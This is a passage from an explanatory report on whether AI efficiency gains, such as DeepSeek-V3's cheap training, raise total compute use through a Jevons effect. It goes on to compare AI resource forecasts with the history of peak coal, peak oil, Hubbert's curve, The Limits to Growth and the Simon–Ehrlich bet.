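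The run was cheap all the same. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates that model as no better than DeepSeek's. Most of the difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of a model's parameters work on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time. Its pretraining therefore took about

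6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

while the 405-billion-parameter Llama model took about 3.6 × 10^25, also 11 times as much.

DeepSeek's numbers, which some people doubted, are consistent with what was already known about training costs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this design, close to the reported total. The model was very efficient, but it still followed the scaling laws. DeepSeek's chief executive didn't think efficiency had removed the need for chips. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

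### Jevons's argument

The economist William Stanley Jevons made the original argument in *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last. He thought Britain would burn more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". One of his examples was the Scottish iron industry, which cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, while its total coal use rose tenfold.

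In economics, a rebound effect is an increase in use that offsets part of the saving from greater efficiency. The Jevons paradox is a rebound larger than the saving. Whether it occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that each chip can do twice as much work as before and the price of the work halves. Customers then buy 2^e times as much work. Each unit of work needs half as many chips, so total chip use changes by a factor of

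2^e/2 = 2^(e−1).

If e is 1.5, chip use rises by 41%. If e is 0.5, it falls by 29%, even though customers buy 41% more work. If e is 1, the extra demand cancels the saving and chip use stays the same.

The formula assumes that companies pass the whole saving on to buyers. A company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to halve its price. If it keeps the old price and customers buy the same amount, chip use falls by half regardless of the elasticity.

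It also assumes that the resource accounts for the whole cost of the service. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of an AI service and a new cooling system halves the electricity the service needs, the price can fall by only 5%. With e at 1.5, customers buy 8% more and electricity use still falls by 46%. A better algorithm saves chips, buildings and electricity together, so it can cause a much larger rebound than the cooling system.

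Finally, the formula holds everything else constant, including the quality of the service, the number of potential customers and the price of chips, all of which have changed in AI.

### Data centres before the AI boom

The best-known evidence against the paradox in computing is *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020), which found that the world's data centres used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, although they did about six times as much computing. Forecasters had expected energy use to grow much faster, but operators bought more efficient servers, kept them busier and moved work from small server rooms to large, well-run sites.

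There may still have been some rebound. The energy needed for a unit of computing fell by more than 80%, and growth in demand offset the whole saving. If lower costs had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have been about 1.03. But the spread of smartphones and online video would have added to demand at any price, so the true elasticity was probably lower. That would mean efficiency gains kept energy use lower than it would otherwise have been.

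Efficiency gains later offset less of the growth in computing. Between 2015 and 2022, data centre workloads rose by 340% and energy use by 20% to 70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that hardware and cooling are approaching physical limits, so energy use will increasingly grow in step with demand for computing.

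### Cheaper tokens and many more of them

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of ordinary computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

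Customers have mostly spent these savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. During 2025 the average price there stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

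Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second and cites an estimate of 5 billion for all providers. Both totals were growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens that the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing only 3.4-fold. Companies can close such a gap by using smaller or more efficient models, or by using more of their chips to serve customers. If they relied on efficiency alone, the average capacity needed per token would have to fall by about two-thirds each year.

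*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours for each token written, depending on the model. At those rates, a 500-token answer would take 0.05 to 1 watt-hour, and an AI agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would take 10 to 200 watt-hours. A request can therefore use more energy than it did a few years ago, even if each token uses much less.

### Estimates of elasticity

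Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far of how demand for tokens responds to price. They compared daily token sales among companies that host the same open-weight models on OpenRouter at different prices. Without allowing for differences between models, they got an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day gave 1.11. With that elasticity, doubling efficiency would increase resource use by 8%.

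Even the estimate of 1.11 overstates how much total demand responds to price, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. The researchers concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. They left the long run open because companies can take years to decide how to use AI.

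*State of AI* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's own data on 100 trillion tokens, reached a similar conclusion. Overall demand responded little to price, but some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total token consumption rose. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a much stronger effect when prices halve, but it uses a simulated market, so the result depends on how the simulated customers behave.

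### Why growth is not proof

Suppose that efficiency doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, so resource use should fall by 29%. If models also become much better at programming that year, and customers want four times as much AI at any given price, resource use instead rises 2.8-fold. It would have risen fourfold without the efficiency gain, so this is not the Jevons paradox, although an observer might call it that.

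Demand for AI computing may have grown after DeepSeek's release for reasons other than efficiency. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, the biggest investment plan of the period, days before Nvidia's shares fell, so it could not have been a response to the sell-off. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans attributes the shortage of AI capacity in the first half of 2026 mainly to a sudden rise in the use of AI for software development. Jevons's iron example has the same weakness, because Britain needed more iron for its railways anyway.

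Even the elasticity implied by the totals depends on which price one uses. If the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year and token use rises tenfold, the elasticity appears to be between 1.0 and 1.4. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, so a lower price per token can't explain the growth. Customers bought more tokens because each token was worth more to them.

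Model releases provide a slightly better test, because any effect on total demand should appear soon afterward. Demirer and colleagues found that major releases in 2025 rarely produced an unusual rise in total token use on OpenRouter. The main exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from xAI. A series of cheaper models could still have raised demand gradually, which this test would not detect.

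Efficiency gains therefore did not reduce total compute use after January 2025, but it is unclear whether they caused it to grow.

### How fast algorithms improve

DeepSeek's model continued a long run of efficiency improvements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated their average pace from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. It added a yearly improvement in how well models use parameters and data to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold gain each year (1.8 to 6.3).

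Ho and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in performance, 60% to 95%, to scaling and the rest to better algorithms. They could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Their trend, extended over nine years, implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they had never observed a gain that large between any two models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that efficiency gains from better algorithms were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. Most of the measured progress came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. At 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together improved efficiency only about 7.9-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence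 Explosion*, reports that the study found a total gain of 6,930-fold from 2012 to 2023, of which only a factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale.

Estimates for recent years can be far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is based on the least compute anyone had used to match an earlier model's capability. This measure includes post-training and progress by followers, who can train on the leaders' output. The table compares the yearly gains.

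| Source | What became more efficient | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a fixed loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, all innovations at large scale | 2.2-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open models at a fixed benchmark score | about 3-fold |
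| MIRI | Matching an earlier model's capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to the one for running models, and got an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes claims of exponential gains in training efficiency. As one check, it uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for a 600th of the training cost. That is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year over roughly seven years, but it reflects cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

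If efficiency improved independently of scale, which is disputed, developers with a fixed number of chips could keep progressing at the usual rate. But University of Chicago researchers found, in a survey published by Epoch AI, that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A chip shortage could therefore slow the efficiency gains that were supposed to relieve it.

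Tadepalli examined an extreme version of this question, whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. The rate of efficiency gains was by far the largest source of uncertainty. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, where a shortage would probably slow progress most.

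### Relief for one input, pressure on another

Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In 2024, Epoch AI envisaged a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. If the compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year, a developer in 2033 could get the same result with about 10^28 FLOP, roughly half of what the whole Colossus 2 site could do in six months in late 2026. Forecasters who assume a capability will always need the same compute will therefore overestimate how long a shortage can delay it.

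Developers rarely settle for matching an old model's capability with fewer resources, and saving one input can increase the need for another. DeepSeek-V3 does about an eleventh as much calculation per token as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but it has 1.7 times as many parameters, and a server has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the KV cache. According to Epoch AI, this greatly reduces the data that has to move between memory and processor, but makes one part of the calculation three to four times larger.

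Cheaper tokens also make more demanding uses affordable. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million chips of Nvidia's latest generation could write about 20 billion tokens a second with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long programming task, they could write 500 million a second, a fortieth as many. If customers respond to lower prices by handing whole projects to AI agents, they can use much more capacity than the efficiency gain freed.

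By spring 2026, AI companies were rationing computing capacity. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Anthropic's subscribers used up their allowances faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its programming assistant reached four million a week. Although better algorithms had made older capabilities very cheap, companies were short of chips for the newest ones.

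## Peak oil and other forecasts of resource exhaustion

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons forecast that Britain's coal use could not keep growing for long. His paradox, that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use, was a reply to people who expected them to save coal. Later forecasters predicted shortages of nitrogen, oil and metals, and in 2024 one of OpenAI's founders compared AI's training data to a fossil fuel.

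### Coal and wheat

Britain mined about 84 million tons of coal in 1861, and output was growing by about 3.5% a year. Jevons extended that growth for a century:

84 million × 1.035^100 ≈ 2.6 billion tons a year.

At that rate British mines would have produced about 100 billion tons by 1970, more than the 83 billion that the geologist Edward Hull thought miners could reach. Jevons expected growth to stop because deeper mines would make coal more expensive, not because the mines would run empty. He expected Britain to lose its industrial lead to countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States.

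American coal output overtook Britain's in 1899. British output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, compared with the 500 million that Jevons's trend would have required. He was right that growth would stop, but much coal stayed in the ground because ships, railways and homes later switched to oil and gas. Jevons had considered petroleum and thought its supply was far more limited than coal's.

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association that the world's wheat eaters, then just over 500 million people, would need all the available wheat land by 1931. Farmers could then feed more people only by raising yields. That required nitrogen fertilizer, which came mainly from a finite nitrate deposit in Chile. Crookes proposed taking nitrogen from the air instead. The Spectator reported his estimate that Niagara Falls alone could power the production of 12 million tons of nitrate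 a year. The magazine recalled the earlier "coal scare" and guessed that "we shall find things not so black as they are painted".

Ten years later the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen (Erisman et al., 2008, *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*). It used heat, pressure and an iron catalyst instead of the electricity Crookes had proposed. Smil, in *Detonator of the population explosion*, estimates that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be alive without this process. Our World in Data cites an estimate that nitrogen fertilizer fed 48% of humanity in 2008.

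Extra farmland did more than ammonia to keep Crookes's shortage from arriving on time. In 1931 the world had too much wheat and prices had collapsed, largely because farmers in the Americas and Australia had ploughed more land than he thought available. Synthetic fertilizer became essential later, as the population kept growing.

### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the best-known forecast of this kind, about American oil, at an industry meeting in San Antonio in March 1956. American output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, and half of all the oil the country had ever produced came from the previous 16 years.

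Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that output of any finite resource starts at zero and returns to zero once the resource runs out. On a chart of yearly output, the area under the whole curve is the total amount ever extracted. Subtracting past output from that total gives the area under the rest of the curve.

Hubbert estimated that the United States could recover 150 billion barrels of oil in total, of which producers had already extracted about 50 billion. Output was still rising, and the decline had to be long because old fields empty slowly, so he had little choice about where to place the peak. He put it at about 1965. A total of 200 billion barrels would delay the peak by only five years, to around 1970.

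He drew these curves by hand. In later work he used an equation, the logistic curve:

P = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

P is yearly output, Q is the amount produced so far, U is the total that producers will ever recover and r is the early growth rate. While Q is small, output grows almost as if there were no limit. It peaks when Q reaches half of U, which is 75 billion barrels if U is 150 billion. American producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels by the end of 1955. At that year's rate of 2.42 billion barrels, they would extract the remaining 22.5 billion in about nine years, which puts the peak in early 1965.

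U is hard to estimate from early data, because the last term in the equation is then close to one whatever U is. Hubbert took his first estimates of U from geologists. He later inferred it by fitting the curve to output data, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. This removed the need to guess U separately, but it works only if output follows a single curve.

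### The old peak and the new one

American oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, compared with Hubbert's forecast of about 3 billion. The date matches the forecast based on the larger of his two estimates of total recoverable oil, which he had included as a generous alternative. By 2008 output had fallen to 1.8 billion barrels, and Hubbert had become famous.

US crude oil output rose again after 2008. It reached 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019), compared with the 1970 record of 9.6 million (E&P, 2018). Output set another record of 13.7 million in 2025, and EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. By 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, well above even Hubbert's larger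 total.

Hubbert's forecast assumed a fixed total of recoverable oil, and that assumption failed. He counted only oil that producers could recover by methods then in use. He knew that they were leaving about two-thirds of the oil underground, but he expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak, not to reverse it. He was right that improvements in the next 10 or 15 years would not change the date of the peak much.

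The new method was to drill sideways through dense rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid so that the oil could flow out. The EIA estimated that this oil, called tight oil, made up 55% of American output in August 2018, or 6.2 million barrels a day. Output from ordinary wells has not passed its 1970 peak. It was about 5 million barrels a day that month, roughly half the 1970 record, even with fields in Alaska and deep water that nobody had found by 1956.

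How much oil is worth recovering also depends on its price. In March 2026 oil companies in the Midland Basin, part of the largest American oil region, needed an average of $69 a barrel to cover the cost of a new well. The average price was $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026. Oil that was not worth drilling for in 2025 became profitable in 2026 because the price rose.

Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that Hubbert's method never had any predictive value, because Hubbert admitted that output could have several peaks. One of Hubbert's own examples was Illinois, where output peaked twice. The second peak was about four times as high as the first and came after geologists began to search with seismographs. This criticism is fair for a century-long forecast, but it goes too far for a fifteen-year one. Hubbert predicted the reversal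 of a trend that had lasted for generations, and the decline went on for almost four decades.

Production of a resource can also follow a bell curve for reasons other than depletion. Deming cites a study of Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal, whose output closely followed a symmetrical bell curve. Output declined because demand fell, and much of the coal is still in the ground.

Hubbert's forecast for the world did much worse. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and forecast that output would peak around 2000 at two and a half times its mid-1950s level, or just under 40 million barrels a day. World crude output in 2025 was 78.9 million barrels a day, according to Rigzone's *OPEC Report Shows Oil Demand Reached Over 105MMBpd in 2025* (2026). There is some support for a weaker forecast, that conventional crude alone would peak. Inman (2010), in *Has the World Already Passed “Peak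 Oil”?*, reported the International Energy Agency's view that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. Conventional fields supplied 97% of the world's oil in 2000 but only 77% in 2024, according to the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025).

### The Limits to Growth

People often remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for a group called the Club of Rome, for predicting that oil and gold would run out before 2000. The claim comes from a table that Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues included to show how growth shortens the life of a reserve. If known reserves would last s years at constant use, and use grows at a rate r, they last

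t = ln(r × s + 1)/r

years. Known oil reserves in 1972 equalled 31 years of use, and use was growing by 3.9% a year, which gives 20 years. The table also showed the result for reserves five times as large, which was 50 years. For gold the two figures were 9 and 29 years.

Critics who quoted only the shorter figures treated known reserves as the whole resource. A reserve is the part of a resource that companies have found and can extract at a profit. Companies have little reason to pay for exploration many decades ahead, so reserves can stay at about 30 years of use for a long time.

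The report centered on World3, a computer model of how population, industry, food, pollution and resources affect one another. In its standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century. Resource extraction then took up so much capital that industrial output fell, followed by population.

In 2008 Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the model's standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that the data most closely matched two runs, one with twice the resources, which still ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a mild decline. But the runs hardly differ before about 2020, so the comparisons show that the model described past growth reasonably well but give almost no evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

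### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages correct themselves, because when a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, look for more, recycle it and find substitutes. In 1980 he made a bet with Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted that population growth would exhaust resources. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the loser would pay the change in the basket's inflation-adjusted price over ten years. By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

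Many people took Simon's win in his bet with Ehrlich as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. A reply from Simon's side, *Luck or Insight*, measured prices in hours of blue-collar work instead and extended the data to 2019.

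| Analysis | How it measures prices | Ten-year periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for consumer prices | 99 | 38.4% |
| *Luck or Insight* | Hours of work | 110 | 54.2% |
| *Luck or Insight*, without war years | Hours of work | 73 | 69.9% |

These results are compatible because wages have risen faster than consumer prices since 1900, so a metal can become more expensive compared with other goods and still take fewer hours of work to buy. The hours needed are a good measure of what people can afford, but they fall whenever the economy becomes more productive, even if the metal is just as hard to find.

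The percentages are all less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. The 99 periods that Kiel and colleagues tested contain only about ten separate decades, and their data end near the top of a commodity boom. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treated the bet as an investment problem and found that, with a careful choice of metals and amounts, Ehrlich should have won more often than not. Prices over one decade depend on recessions, wars and cartels as well as scarcity. The price of tin fell by more than half during the original bet, partly because a group of governments that had been supporting the price ran out of money in 1985.

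### When the substitute is late

Ammonia and shale oil arrived in time, but not every expected substitute does. In the same paper in which he underestimated oil, Hubbert expected nuclear power to replace fossil fuels. He assumed that breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, would become standard in the "comparatively near future", but seventy years later only a handful exist. Fossil fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

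Shale oil eventually lifted American output above its 1970 level, but this took 48 years. In the meantime the country imported oil and went through the price shocks of the 1970s. New supply is slow to develop even where the technology is familiar. The IEA finds that a new conventional oil project takes almost 20 years on average to go from exploration licence to first barrel.

The examples people remember are also a biased sample. Crookes's speech is famous because Haber succeeded. If Haber's process had taken another fifty years to work, the world would have had to farm far more land or feed far fewer people.

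### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, applied the language of peak oil to AI at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said, according to a news report that Low (2024) republished. He also called data "the fossil fuel of AI", as quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet.

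Sutskever forecast that "pre-training as we know it" would end, but he did not say that AI progress would stop. He thought existing data could take AI further, and he expected AI agents and synthetic data to come next. Whether the forecast came true is hard to judge, because developers have changed how they prepare training text so much that both answers are defensible. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before.

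The British mathematician Clive Humby said in 2006 that data was the new oil, meaning that it was valuable but needed refining. Elon Musk agreed with Sutskever in January 2025, saying that AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training the previous year. OpenMined disputes that the supply has been used up, because it counts private records as part of it.

Hubbert's method starts from a curve that has to return to zero because people burn the oil. Training does not use text up, so the comparison fails at that first step. The size of the largest training set therefore resembles the running total, Q in Hubbert's equation, which rises and then levels off. The peak comes in the amount of new text that each generation of models adds. If training sets followed a logistic curve towards the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, they would reach that peak at 150 trillion and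 keep growing afterwards.

New text also accumulates much faster than new oil. Hubbert could ignore new oil because the existing supply had taken 500 million years to form. If the web grows by 5% a year, the effective stock gains about 15 trillion tokens annually, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. But AI now writes a large part of that new text, so the supply of new human writing is smaller.

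### How the AI forecasts compare

The 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out is the closest to Hubbert's. Villalobos and colleagues counted the text that developers could use by the methods of the time, and then better filtering made ordinary web pages usable, much as fracking did for dense rock. The main difference is speed. Hubbert's forecast for the United States held for about half a century, while the stock of text needed a thirtyfold correction within two years. Adding a third to the stock of oil delayed Hubbert's peak by five years, but adding a third to the stock of text delays full use by only

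log(1.33)/log(2.4) ≈ 0.33 years,

or four months.

Like Jevons, Carey and CSET extended an exponential trend to an absurd result, such as 2.6 billion tons of coal a year or a training run that cost as much as the whole US economy. All three were right that the trend could not last, but both trends ended before they reached the limit, and for other reasons. British coal output stopped growing while the mines still held plenty of coal. The 3.4-month doubling of training compute stopped when the largest runs cost a few million dollars.

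Synthetic data is to AI training what factory-made ammonia was to farming, a substitute for a limited supply. Wheat grows equally well on nitrogen from a factory or from Chile, but synthetic data comes close to being that good a substitute only in mathematics and code, where software can check the answers.

Hubbert's curve does not apply to chips and electricity, which are produced each year in amounts that investment can raise. The modern oil industry is a better comparison than the oil in the ground. According to the IEA, nearly 90% of investment in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone into making up for declining fields. Chip factories do not deplete as oil fields do, so new investment can go mostly into growth. But supplies of both oil and chips can fail for reasons other than scarcity. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 cut off oil that was plentiful underground,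 and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips on one island, Taiwan.

The result of a Simon–Ehrlich bet on memory chips would again depend on the dates. Someone who bet in October 2025 that DDR5 would cost more a year later would have won, since the price rose more than fivefold. Someone who made a similar bet on DRAM at the start of the 2022 slump would have lost. Neither result would show whether memory is becoming scarcer in the long run.

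The risk that substitutes will arrive too late is greater for AI than it was for oil, because demand is growing faster. World oil output took ten years to double during its fastest growth, while demand for training text, at 2.4-fold a year, would grow more than 6,000-fold in ten years. Filtering arrived soon enough because software can spread in months, but new power plants and chip factories take years to build.
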